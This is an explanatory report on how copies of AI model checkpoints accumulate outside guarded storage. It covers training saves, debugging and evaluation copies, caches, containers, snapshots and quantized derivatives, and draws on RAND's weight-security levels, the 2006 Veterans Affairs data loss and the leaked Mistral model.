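# Copies of AI model checkpoints outside controlled storage

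## What a checkpoint is and why an extra copy matters

A checkpoint is a file, or more often a set of files, that holds the state of an AI model at one moment. AI developers save checkpoints throughout training and keep the important ones in guarded storage, because anyone who has the files and suitable hardware can run the model. Ordinary work produces more copies. An engineer puts one on a shared disk to investigate a crash, a colleague takes another for an evaluation, and some of these copies remain after the work is done. A stray copy is one that sits outside the guarded storage, or one that its owners no longer track. The people who make stray copies are mostly staff who are allowed to use the model and need it for their work. A stray copy may never be stolen, but it makes theft of the model easier.

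### The files and where they sit

A checkpoint mainly contains the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers a neural network multiplies and adds to turn an input into an output. A training program starts the weights at random values, then adjusts each one slightly, many times over, to make the output fit the training data better. The architecture specifies where each weight goes in the network. It can be described in a few pages, and together with the weights it forms a model that can run.

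Resuming an interrupted training run requires the optimizer state as well as the weights. The optimizer is the training algorithm, and its state consists of the running records it keeps for each parameter. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps an average of the recent adjustments computed from the training data and an average of their squares. Some checkpoints contain only the weights, since the optimizer state isn't needed to run the model.

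Developers also make new files from the weights. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, which shrinks the file but makes the model somewhat less accurate. An adapter is a small set of added parameters that changes how a base model behaves, and it does nothing without that model. The best-known kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Quantized models and adapters are both derivatives, meaning files made from a model's weights or outputs. Fine-tuned, merged and distilled models are also derivatives.

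A controlled store is a storage system that restricts access to weights, logs that access and has a named owner. Scratch storage is fast disk space that users of a computing cluster share for temporary files, and administrators often run an automatic job that deletes files past a certain age. A checkpoint on scratch storage is bit for bit the same as the one in the controlled store, but it is protected differently.

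### How large the files are

The size of a set of weights follows from two numbers:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

This report uses two example models throughout. One has 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up 70 billion × 16 / 8 = 140 billion bytes, or 140 gigabytes (GB). The other has one trillion parameters and takes up 2 terabytes (TB) at the same precision.

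| Bits per parameter | 70 billion parameters | One trillion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 140 GB | 2 TB |
| 8 | 70 GB | 1 TB |
| 4 | 35 GB | 500 GB |

Optimizer state pushes the other way. If Adam's two records take 32 bits each, they add 8 bytes per parameter, which for the smaller model comes to 560 GB on top of the 140 GB of weights. So the checkpoint that an engineer needs for restarting a run can be five times the size of the one that a colleague needs for running the model, or larger still if it also holds a high-precision copy of the weights. (The formula ignores small overheads in the file format, which don't matter at this scale.)

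### RAND's report and its five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 attack vectors, or routes by which an attacker could get hold of a company's weights, and recommends measures to close them, including fewer authorized copies and limits on how fast data can leave. RAND (2024), a nonprofit American research organization, published the report, which rests mainly on interviews with 32 experts (its conclusion says 31). Fourteen of them were senior staff at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models of the day, and the rest came from government, the security industry and independent research.

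The scope is narrower than the title suggests. Nevo and colleagues assume frontier models whose weights take up terabytes, like the larger of the two examples above. They leave out models whose weights are already public, since guarding one copy of a file achieves nothing if anyone can download it. If a company privately fine-tunes a public model, the base model needs no guarding, but the company's changes may.

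The report sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defines a security level (SL) against each. The table's last column gives the experts' rating, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), of how feasible it is for each class to exploit extra copies.

| Level | Attackers the level is meant to stop | Rough upper scale of one operation | Feasibility of exploiting extra copies |
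| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | 2 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | 2 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | 3 |
| SL4 | Leading state-level institutions in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million, with state resources | 5 |
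| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, with state resources | 5 |

None of these levels guarantees security. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers in question, or most of them. The wording is weaker for SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so, and in 2024 RAND judged that level to be out of reach. The threat model leaves out malicious insiders at SL2 and includes them from SL3. That omission matters less for stray copies, because a loyal employee can make one simply for convenience.

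A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reproduces the five definitions unchanged and applies them to the know-how behind AI models. It also keeps extra copies on its list of routes. According to the report, weights are easier to defend in one respect, because a company can gather them on a few secured servers, whereas know-how is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Keeping count of the copies is therefore at least a realistic aim for weights.

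### Extra copies as a route to the weights

RAND lists "Additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among the ways to bypass the main security system, alongside misconfigured systems and neglected alternative logins. An attacker who uses such a copy does not have to break into the controlled store.

RAND describes two ways such copies arise. Some are made on purpose, as backups or as local copies for a research team, but the security team either doesn't know about them or hasn't invested in protecting them. Others are left behind by accident, as checkpoints and other files from a training run or as copies a researcher meant to be temporary, and nobody remembers they exist. The two kinds need different remedies. A deliberate copy has a user who can answer questions about it and will probably object if it disappears, but someone has to search for a forgotten copy because there is nobody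 to ask.

RAND's evidence for this route comes from outside AI. Someone stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop, which held records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. Attackers got into backups of Uber's user databases, which were kept in a less secure environment than the production system. Several companies threw out hard drives without properly destroying the data on them. In 2017, a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street with details of patrols and camera locations on it. These cases show that organizations lose sensitive data through secondary copies, but they are weak evidence of how often that happens with model weights, which are far bulkier than personnel records.

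Each rating in the table is a rough estimate of how likely a single operation by that class of attacker is to succeed with the route. The target is assumed to be an average technology company with only common defences, not one that has reached the level in the same row. An operation succeeds if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if more steps must follow. The scores are not true averages, because most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. Nevo and colleagues describe them as a "center of mass" of opinion. Still, the experts disagreed relatively little about this family of routes. Extra copies score 2 even for amateurs, while model extraction, in which an attacker works out the weights from the answers to very many queries, scores 1 for the three weakest classes and only 3 for the strongest.

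RAND generally places measures against a route in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1. Given that last figure, controls on extra copies would start at SL1, but the explicit ones start only at SL2. RAND adjusted the levels through further consultation, so this isn't exactly an error. Still, a company that stops at SL1 has little protection against a route that the experts thought amateurs could use.

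### Why one weak copy is enough

Someone who steals a model's weights gets nearly everything the developer was protecting. Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 report, explained why in a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The thief avoids the cost of training, which was an estimated $78 million for GPT-4, while running a large language model usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) at the time. The developer can't monitor the thief's queries, because the thief runs the model on other machines. The thief can also use further training to remove safeguards that the developer trained into the model. The thief may still need details of the architecture and some skill in machine learning, but Nevo considered these "fairly small potatoes".

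All of this applies equally to a forgotten checkpoint and the master copy, provided the checkpoint comes from late enough in training to be about as capable. Stealing a checkpoint by copying it also leaves the original in place, so its owner may not notice, and no one can recall the file once it has spread. Nevo and colleagues conclude that an attacker can still steal the weights if less secure copies exist, even where security is otherwise comprehensive.

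Adding layers of defence around a store makes a breach less likely. If an attacker must get through three independent layers, and each fails 10% of the time, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Adding copies makes a breach more likely, because the attacker needs to reach only one of them.

If the store has a 0.1% chance of exposure in a year and a second copy on a laptop has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − (0.999 × 0.95), or about 5.1%. Spending heavily to make the store ten times safer would lower the total to about 5.0%, while deleting the laptop copy would lower it to 0.1%.

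### Twenty copies at one per cent

The general formula assumes *n* copies, each with the same yearly chance *p* of exposure, and assumes that the exposures are independent of one another. A given copy gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* get through with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one does not is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 20 copies and *p* = 1% per year, the chance of at least one exposure in a year is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. The 1% is invented for illustration, and exposure here means only that someone who shouldn't have the copy can reach it. Halving the number of copies lowers the chance to 9.6%, and halving the risk of each copy lowers it to 9.5%, so at this scale the two have about the same effect. If the same 20 copies stay in place for five years, the chance of at least one exposure reaches 63%.

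Nevo applied the same formula to people in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. If 50 employees can read the full weights and a chief executive is 98% confident in each of them, the chance that at least one leaks the weights is still almost two-thirds. He doubted that any chief executive knows 50 people that well.

In practice, copies don't carry equal risks. A second copy inside the controlled store adds very little, while one on a laptop or an old scratch disk may add a lot. If 19 copies each carry a 0.1% risk and one carries a 10% risk, the total risk is 11.7%. Deleting one of the low-risk copies lowers the total to 11.6%, while deleting the high-risk copy lowers it to 1.9%. A count of copies can therefore mislead. A company that goes from 20 copies to 10 by removing the well-kept ones, which are the easiest to find, has barely reduced its risk.

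The risks are also not independent. Copies on the same cluster share administrators, passwords and software flaws, so one break-in may expose them all. If all 20 copies were always exposed together, the chance of an exposure would be 1%, the same as for a single copy. If no two were ever exposed in the same year, it would be 20%. The 18% figure is near the top of that range, and the chance will be lower for copies that share one well-run system. The formula fits best when copies are scattered over different machines and managed by different people, and these copies are also the hardest to track.

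## How training, debugging and evaluation produce copies

Most copies of a model begin with the training job, which writes its state to disk many times a day in case a machine fails. Staff copy some of those saves for other work, and they rarely plan when to delete the copies.

### Why a training run saves so often

A large model trains on thousands of accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) at once. They all work on the same set of weights and update it in step, so when one fails, the whole job stops and restarts from its last checkpoint. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs computing benchmarks, built a model of these failures from Meta's training of Llama 3, in which 16,000 accelerators suffered 419 failures in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. Its figures imply about 48 failures a day for a cluster of 100,000. (The accompanying text calls this growth exponential, but the figures grow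 in simple proportion to the number of accelerators.)

Saving too often wastes time as well. *Every Activation Boosted*, which describes the training of the one-trillion-parameter open model Ling-1T, contains a simple calculation of the best interval. Suppose each save costs *C* minutes of training, the job fails *F* times a day, a restart takes *A* minutes, and *s* is the number of minutes between saves. The time lost per day is

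*E* = 1440·*C*/*s* + *F*·*s*/2 + *F*·*A*

There are 1440/*s* saves in a day, and each costs *C*. A failure strikes halfway between two saves on average, so it throws away *s*/2 minutes of work before the restart even begins. A longer interval reduces the cost of saving but increases the work lost. The total is smallest when these two costs are equal, which happens at

*s* = √(2880·*C*/*F*)

According to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the Ling-1T team saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes. That would be the best interval if, for example, the job failed once a day and each save delayed training by 48 seconds. The developers of Apertus, an open model trained on the Swiss supercomputer Alps, used the older Young–Daly formula, which amounts to the same calculation. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that they used the result to set an interval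 of 250 iterations (updates of the weights).

MLCommons starts from a stricter rule of thumb, about 20 checkpoints between expected failures. That means saving every 9.3 minutes with 16,000 accelerators and every 1.5 minutes with 100,000. Shared storage seems to receive checkpoints less often. *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (Lockwood, 2025) examined 85,000 checkpoints from 40 training runs, each on more than 1,024 GPUs. In one run, which trained a model with about 800 billion parameters, shared storage received a new checkpoint every 40 minutes.

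The survey averages about 2,100 checkpoints per run. Lockwood works for VAST Data, which sells the storage systems that supplied the data. Those systems couldn't record what the GPU machines wrote to their own disks, so his count leaves out checkpoints that never reached shared storage. It also counts files as they were written, so it doesn't show how many the developers kept.

### What a checkpoint for resuming contains

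A checkpoint that can restart training takes up at least seven times as much space as the 16-bit weights (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *LLMTailor*). Training does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers because that is faster. But many adjustments to a weight are too small to change a 16-bit number, so the training program keeps a 32-bit master copy of every weight. It also keeps Adam's two running averages in 32 bits.

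| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | 70 billion parameters | One trillion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB | 2 TB |
| 32-bit master weights | 4 | 280 GB | 4 TB |
| Adam's average of recent adjustments | 4 | 280 GB | 4 TB |
| Adam's average of their squares | 4 | 280 GB | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 980 GB | 14 TB |

Published checkpoint sizes roughly agree. MLCommons gives 912 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model. Its benchmark probably counts in binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger than decimal ones, so the decimal size would be 979 GB. For a one-trillion-parameter model, MLCommons gives 15 TB, while a presentation by OpenSFS (2026), a group that supports open-source file systems, gives 18 TB for the same benchmark. Lockwood uses 14 bytes per parameter in his survey but suggests 16 as a rule of thumb on his website.

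Reported sizes differ much more when some authors use "checkpoint" to mean only the weights. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, *BitSnap* (2025) gives a checkpoint size of 2.3 TB. *An Efficient Checkpointing System for Large Machine Learning Model Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues) gives 700 GB because it counts only the weights, at four bytes each.

In the common setup that Sun and colleagues describe, each GPU writes its own piece of the optimizer state, which spreads the work. The program usually gathers the 16-bit weights into a single file so that people can run the model at any time. A checkpoint made only for crash recovery therefore includes a ready-to-use version of the model.

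The optimizer files matter too, because they contain the master weights. Deleting the 140 GB weights file but keeping the full set of optimizer shards leaves a complete copy of the model, at higher precision than the one people normally run. A single shard is a much smaller problem. With 64 GPUs, matching the number of processes MLCommons uses for its 70-billion-parameter test, each shard contains about one sixty-fourth of the master weights.

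### What remains on disk after a run

Large training jobs often save checkpoints in two steps. The GPU machines quickly write the checkpoint to their own disks, and the system then copies it to shared storage while training continues. Lockwood inferred this from the timing of the data he saw. The local files usually survive a crash, since only about 5% of the failures in Meta's run disabled a whole machine. The copy in shared storage protects against those failures.

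The same checkpoint is therefore in two places for a while, and the local copy remains until a later save overwrites it or someone wipes the disk. A developer may add a backup at another site. The training job also holds replicas of the weights in memory, because groups of GPUs process different parts of the data with identical weights. Only one group has to write its state to disk, and the replicas in memory disappear when the job ends.

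Recovering from a crash requires only the latest checkpoint, or perhaps the last few in case the newest is damaged, but Xu and colleagues found in 2024 that the usual practice was to keep them all. They trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, and saved a checkpoint every 20 epochs. Each checkpoint of the largest version, which has 1.5 billion parameters, takes up 5.9 GB, so 2,000 epochs produce about 100 checkpoints totalling 590 GB. When they added a routine that regularly deleted outdated checkpoints, storage use stayed constant.

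Xu and colleagues also warned that deleting early checkpoints may lose useful information. Researchers return to old checkpoints when they discover that a fault began days earlier, and they start new experiments from them. They need only a selection of old checkpoints for these purposes, but a program that keeps everything by default doesn't choose which ones to save.

Even a small training job can leave many copies of a model. Sun and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model further on medical texts, using eight GPUs and saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. The checkpoints took up about 1.8 TB, equivalent to 16 complete copies of the model at 14 bytes per parameter.

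On larger systems, accumulated checkpoints can take up much of the storage. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of training on 504 GPUs, identifies them as the main reason storage use grew over 55 days on a system with a capacity of about 2,252 TB. Zheng (2025), in a presentation from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility in the United States, estimated that 1,000 checkpoints would take up a petabyte (1,000 TB).

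Developers of very large models have to delete most full checkpoints because they would soon run out of space. If the one-trillion-parameter example saved 14 TB every 48 minutes, it would produce 420 TB a day and fill the 2,252 TB system in less than six days. Copies that contain only the weights are a seventh of the size, so developers have much less need to delete them to save space.

Newer tools save space by writing only some of a model's layers at each save. Sun and colleagues alternated between odd and even layers, which halved the storage, and then assembled a complete checkpoint from two successive saves. When they resumed training from that checkpoint, the final loss (the error that training tries to reduce) was practically the same as in the original run. *LayerCheck* (2026) describes a tool that saves fast-changing layers more often than slow ones and recovers the model by combining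 the latest version of each layer. With either tool, the partial saves on a disk may together contain the whole model, even if no single save is complete.

### Copies for debugging and evaluation

To find out why the training loss suddenly jumped, an engineer has to replay the minutes before the jump. The replay needs the weights, the optimizer state, the position in the training data and the state of the random-number generator. Sun and colleagues point out that a missing optimizer state can by itself make training unstable. The engineer then can't tell the original fault from the new one.

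So the engineer takes the full 980 GB checkpoint and has to copy it somewhere safe before the training job's cleanup routine deletes it. The copy stays at least until someone has explained the fault. If the fault never recurs, there may be no clear point at which the work is finished and the copy is no longer needed.

Evaluation produces smaller copies but more of them. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes how one team built a small Tamil language model, training it on a rented machine for 147.7 hours. About every two hours, a program on a DGX Spark, an Nvidia desktop computer for AI work, fetched the newest complete checkpoint, which was about 33 GB. At that rate, it would have made more than 70 transfers over the run. The team converted intermediate checkpoints to a widely used format and evaluated them on the desktop machines while training continued. After training, the rented machine shut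 itself down permanently once it had confirmation that the final checkpoint was safe.

The training software renamed its latest checkpoint at every save, so a file could change its name halfway through a transfer. The fetching program therefore started by making a hard link, which is a second name for the same data on the disk. A hard link takes up almost no extra space, but the data stays on the disk as long as any name for it remains, so the link can preserve a checkpoint that the training software has supposedly deleted.

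This made sense for a small team that needed to keep its work after its computer rental ended. If a developer of a closely guarded model did the same, it would regularly copy full checkpoints from the cluster to machines on people's desks.

Format conversion is one of several evaluation steps that leave files behind. Training and evaluation software often use different layouts for the weights, so someone writes a second set of files containing the same numbers. *Agaram 2.5B* reports a test in which the converted model produced nearly the same outputs as the original, with the same most likely next token at every position. When a conversion passes such a test, anyone who wants to run the model can use either set of files.

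The evaluation job may then copy the files to the local disk of every machine it uses, because loading 140 GB over the network at each start is slow. This is called staging. A test on 32 machines creates 32 copies, or about 4.5 TB in total. A well-written job deletes them when it finishes, but a job that crashes or hits its time limit may leave them behind.

Download caches can create copies without users noticing. When a program fetches a model by name, the library that handles the download usually saves the files in a hidden folder so that the next request is faster. Many users don't look in this folder until the disk is full. Each user account may have its own cache, so two people who load the same model on the same workstation can end up with two copies.

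Weights also persist in container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run so that it behaves the same on any machine. Some engineers include the weights in the image for convenience. Images consist of layers, and deleting the weights in a later layer only hides them, because the earlier layer still contains the data. A registry, which stores images for a team, may keep old versions for months, and every machine that runs the image downloads its own copy.

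Each server that answers users' requests holds a copy of the weights in memory, and operators often keep another on disk so that the server can restart quickly. Researchers who don't want to wait for time on the cluster copy the weights to workstations and laptops, often in a quantized version that needs less memory.

### How scratch storage keeps and deletes files

Many of these copies begin on scratch storage, because it has the most free space and users don't need permission to use it. Administrators keep it usable with quotas and purges. A quota limits how much data each user or project can store, and often how many files. A purge automatically deletes old files, typically after weeks or months.

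Whether a purge deletes a checkpoint depends on how it measures the file's age. The file system records when each file was last read and when its contents last changed. If the purge uses the last read, any program that opens the checkpoint resets its age, so an evaluation script that runs every week will preserve it indefinitely without anyone intending it. If the purge uses the last change, reading has no effect, but users can reset the date with a standard command called touch, and a short script can do this for thousands of files. Computing centres often forbid this, but it is hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

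Users can also copy the file to storage that has no purge. People who worry about losing a checkpoint are likely to do this shortly before the deadline, so a purge can lead to an extra copy that nothing will delete automatically. Quotas have a similar side effect. A user who runs out of space may ask a colleague to store the files, and the system then lists the colleague as the owner.

Deleting a file doesn't always remove its data. Many storage systems take snapshots, which are read-only records of all the files at a given moment. The system keeps the old data for as long as any snapshot refers to it, so anyone with access to Monday night's snapshot can recover a checkpoint that a user deleted on Tuesday. Administrators often use snapshots for home and project directories but leave them off for scratch storage because files there change too fast. Backups can preserve a deleted file for much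 longer.

### One checkpoint over a week

RAND describes leftover checkpoints and researchers' temporary copies but gives no count of them, so the week described below is an invented example. It traces a single checkpoint of the 70-billion-parameter model. In the example, scratch storage deletes files that nobody has read for 60 days, and project directories have nightly snapshots that expire after 30 days.

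On Monday the training job on 64 GPUs saves a checkpoint, which consists of the 140 GB weights file and 64 optimizer shards of about 13 GB each. The files go to the machines' own disks and then to shared scratch storage, and the next save overwrites the copies on the machines' disks. The team's lead copies the checkpoint to the controlled store, which makes a protected backup overnight. On Tuesday the loss jumps, and an engineer copies Monday's checkpoint to her own scratch directory to investigate.

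On Wednesday an evaluator converts the weights, which produces 28 files of 5 GB each in a project directory, and runs tests on four machines. The job copies the files to each machine and deletes them afterwards, except on one machine that crashes before the files are deleted. On Thursday a colleague downloads the converted model to a shared workstation, and another builds a container image that includes it. On Friday a researcher puts a 4-bit version on a laptop before a trip. On Saturday the evaluator deletes the converted files from the project directory.

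| Place | Owner | Files | Size | Why it is still there on Sunday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled store | Named owner of the store | 65 | 980 GB | It is the official copy |
| Backup of the store | Storage team | 65 | 980 GB | It protects the official copy |
| Scratch, training directory | Training team | 65 | 980 GB | The job keeps old saves |
| Scratch, personal directory | Engineer | 65 | 980 GB | She hasn't found the fault |
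| Snapshot of the project directory | Evaluator, who thinks it is gone | 28 | 140 GB | The snapshot lasts 30 days |
| Disk of the crashed machine | Nobody in particular | 28 | 140 GB | The clean-up step never ran |
| Cache on the workstation | Colleague | 28 | 140 GB | The cache has no time limit |
| Container registry | Colleague who built the image | 28 | 140 GB | The registry keeps old versions |
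| Laptop | Researcher | 1 | 35 GB | The trip isn't over |

By the end of the week there are nine copies in 373 files, totaling about 4.5 TB. Seven are stray, and any one of them is enough to run the model, though the laptop version is slightly less accurate.

If nobody opens or deletes any of these files for the next three months, the snapshot expires after 30 days and the purge removes both scratch copies after 60. These automatic rules eliminate 82% of the stray data but only three of the seven stray copies. The copies on the crashed machine, the workstation, the registry and the laptop remain, totaling 455 GB. If the chance of exposure depends on the number of copies and where they are, these deletions reduce the risk much less than they reduce the amount of stray data. If the engineer's test script opens her scratch copy once a month, the purge never removes it.

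### Data taken home from the Department of Veterans Affairs

RAND's best-documented example shows how a careful employee can create a stray copy and lose track of it. In May 2006, a burglar stole a laptop and an external hard drive from the home of a data analyst at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). RAND says the laptop held records on 17.5 million people.

According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Issues Related to the Loss of VA Information* (2006), the laptop contained no VA data, and the records were on the analyst's own external drive. The largest file he thought was on the drive had about 26 million records, 19.6 million of them with social security numbers.

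RAND's figure comes from a later estimate of the number of people at risk. *V.A. Laptop Is Recovered, Its Data Intact* (Files, 2006) reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs had lowered its estimate from 26.5 million to 17.5 million after allowing for deaths and duplicate records. *Department of Veterans Affairs* (Panangala, 2006), a briefing for Congress from that August, still gave about 26.5 million veterans and spouses. So 17.5 million is a reasonable figure for the people affected, but RAND names the wrong device.

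The analyst was allowed to use the databases at work. He had been taking data home since 2003, on CDs, DVDs, floppy disks and later a flash drive, and he told investigators that he had never asked for permission. Much of the data was for what he called his "fascination project", an attempt to check the answers that some 7,000 veterans had given in a survey. It took more time than he could spare at the office, so he did it at home. His managers described him as dedicated and meticulous, and his latest appraisal had given him the highest rating.

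He could not recall working on the project in 2006. He was sure he had copied the largest file to the drive, but he couldn't remember whether he had deleted it before the burglary. The drive had no encryption or password. He had kept it out of sight, in a different part of the house from the laptop, and thought that was safe enough.

Nobody at the department had a list of what the analyst had taken, and his immediate supervisor admitted that he did not know which projects the analyst was working on. The analyst reconstructed the contents of the stolen drive partly from CDs and a flash drive that the burglar had left behind, and investigators found the same files on them. The analyst reported the theft the day it happened, but the department's head did not hear of it for almost two weeks. The VA Office of Inspector General established the extent of the loss in one interview.

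The department's rules did not prohibit employees from taking protected data home or storing it on their own computers. The employee's managers said they would have refused him permission to take so much data home, but he never asked, and they did not know he was doing it. The authorities recovered the laptop and the drive in late June, and the FBI was highly confident that nobody had compromised the files.

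Afterwards the department required staff to get a supervisor's approval before taking confidential data away from work, as Panangala notes. That rule does little about copies that stay in the office. In January 2007 an IT specialist at a VA medical centre in Alabama reported that a department-owned external hard drive was missing. He had used it to back up research data from his desktop computer, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Administrative Investigation, Loss of VA Information, VA Medical Center, Birmingham, AL*.

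## Quantized models, adapters and other derivatives as copies

In the invented week, the laptop held a 35 GB file made from 140 GB of weights, and that file could still run the model. A company has to decide whether its rules on copies cover such a file. If the rules cover only exact copies, staff can follow them and still leave something nearly as valuable on a laptop, but if they cover everything made from the model, the list of copies fills up with files that matter little. The decision depends mostly on how much of the model's ability a file preserves and whether the file can run on its own.

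### How quantization works

Quantization replaces each weight with a small whole number, or code. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, set out the basic method, which splits the weights into groups and rounds each group separately. With *b* bits per code:

scale = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^*b* − 1)

code = round((weight − smallest weight) / scale)

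The file stores the codes and each group's scale and smallest weight. To run the model, the software multiplies each code by its group's scale and adds the group's smallest weight, which recovers every weight to within half a scale step.

Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45 and each code has 4 bits, so the codes run from 0 to 15. The scale is 0.75 / 15 = 0.05. A weight of 0.12 gives (0.12 + 0.30) / 0.05 = 8.4, which rounds to 8 and decodes to 0.10. If the largest weight is 3.45 instead, the scale rises to 0.25 and the same weight decodes to 0.20. One extreme value generally makes the other weights in its group less accurate. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) identifies these outliers as the main obstacle to 4-bit storage. Smaller groups limit the damage but need more scales, which take up space.

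| How the file stores the weights | Bits per weight | 70 billion parameters | One trillion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4-bit codes, before scales | 4 | 35 GB | 500 GB |
| 4-bit codes, with a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit smallest weight per 128 weights | 4.25 | 37 GB | 531 GB |
| 4-bit codes, with an 8-bit scale per 16 weights | 4.5 | 39 GB | 563 GB |

The last row is for NVFP4, a format from the chip maker Nvidia. Its codes are symmetric around zero, so it doesn't need to store a smallest weight.

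Quantized files are often somewhat larger than their nominal bit width implies because developers leave the more sensitive parts of a model at 16 bits. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's NVFP4 version quantizes only the experts, the blocks of which the model uses a few for each token. A 4-bit version of a one-trillion-parameter model in ubergarm's *Kimi K2 Thinking GGUF* averages 4.549 bits per weight and takes up about 584 GB.

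### How much accuracy quantization costs

In most measurements, the loss from 4-bit quantization is a few percentage points or less. Kurtić and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations on Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Several smaller tests followed. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares the 8-billion-parameter Llama with its NVFP4 version, using 200 questions per benchmark. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) gives results for a model that works through a problem at length before answering. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) covers a practical task in Finnish.

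| Model and test | Stored as | Score at 16 bits | Score when quantized | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B, standard benchmarks | 4-bit | 84.4 | 84.0 | Kurtić and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B, harder benchmarks | 4-bit | 41.7 | 40.6 | Kurtić and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | NVFP4 | 85.8 | 82.0 | *Inference for Reasoning Models* |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | NVFP4 | 57.7 | 56.4 | *Inference for Reasoning Models* |
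| Reasoning model, five benchmarks | 4-bit, two methods | 63.5 | 62.2 and 65.2 | *Quantized Reasoning Models* |
| Reasoning model, five benchmarks | 3-bit, two methods | 63.5 | 56.0 and 57.3 | *Quantized Reasoning Models* |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Finnish health records | 4-bit | 95.3 | 92.1 | *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval* |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Finnish health records | 8-bit | 95.3 | 65.1 | *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval* |

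The last row is odd, since 8 bits should preserve more than 4. A possible explanation is that some 8-bit schemes round both the weights and the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it runs. Kurtić and colleagues saw a noticeable drop at this model size when they stored both as 8-bit integers, and largely removed it by rescaling the numbers before rounding. If the Finnish result has the same cause, the file still held a good model and the software ran it badly. A poor score is therefore a weak reason to leave a quantized file unguarded.

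The loss grows with the difficulty of the task. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that quantization reduced performance on hard competition mathematics by up to four times as much as on primary-school arithmetic. The paper describes 4-bit weights as nearly lossless and 3-bit weights as risky. The average score of its smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 48.7 to 47.4 at 4 bits with the better of two methods, and to 38.1 at 3 bits.

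Better quantization methods recover part of the lost accuracy. In *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations kept 95.4% of its accuracy with simple rounding and 98.6% with a more careful method. A developer can also train the quantized model to imitate the original. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Nvidia's NVFP4 version, made this way, kept a median of 99.5% of the original's accuracy over 35 benchmarks.

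Some models are trained to work with 4-bit weights before release, so anyone who takes their 4-bit files has the version that the developer tests and serves, not a reduced copy. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* explains that the Chinese developer trained the model of that name, which ubergarm repackaged, in this way. The software developer Simon Willison noted that its files take up 594 GB, compared with 1.03 TB for the earlier Kimi K2.

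Quantization also makes a copy easier to use. At 16 bits, the weights of Llama 3.1 70B need at least two 80 GB graphics processors, but at 4 bits they fit on one, as *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) points out. An 8-bit or 4-bit copy therefore deserves the same protection as the original. The case is weaker at 3 bits and below, particularly for small models, but protecting all quantized copies alike is simpler for a company than testing each file to see how much capability it has lost.

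### The leaked Mistral model

In January 2024, a quantized copy of a model from the French company Mistral leaked. A user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files, labelled miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The same day, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that users found the model approached GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest openly released model, in most early tests.

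Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed the leak. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer and said the copy was a quantized, watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2. He seems not to have demanded its removal. He left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster consider attribution, and the files were still there when VentureBeat published its article.

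The leaked copy had lost some precision but was still one of the best models available to download. Another user soon posted an "unquantized" version. Converting the quantized weights back to 16-bit numbers can't restore the precision lost in rounding, but it makes them better suited to further training. The watermark may have helped Mistral identify the source, but it didn't stop the copy from spreading.

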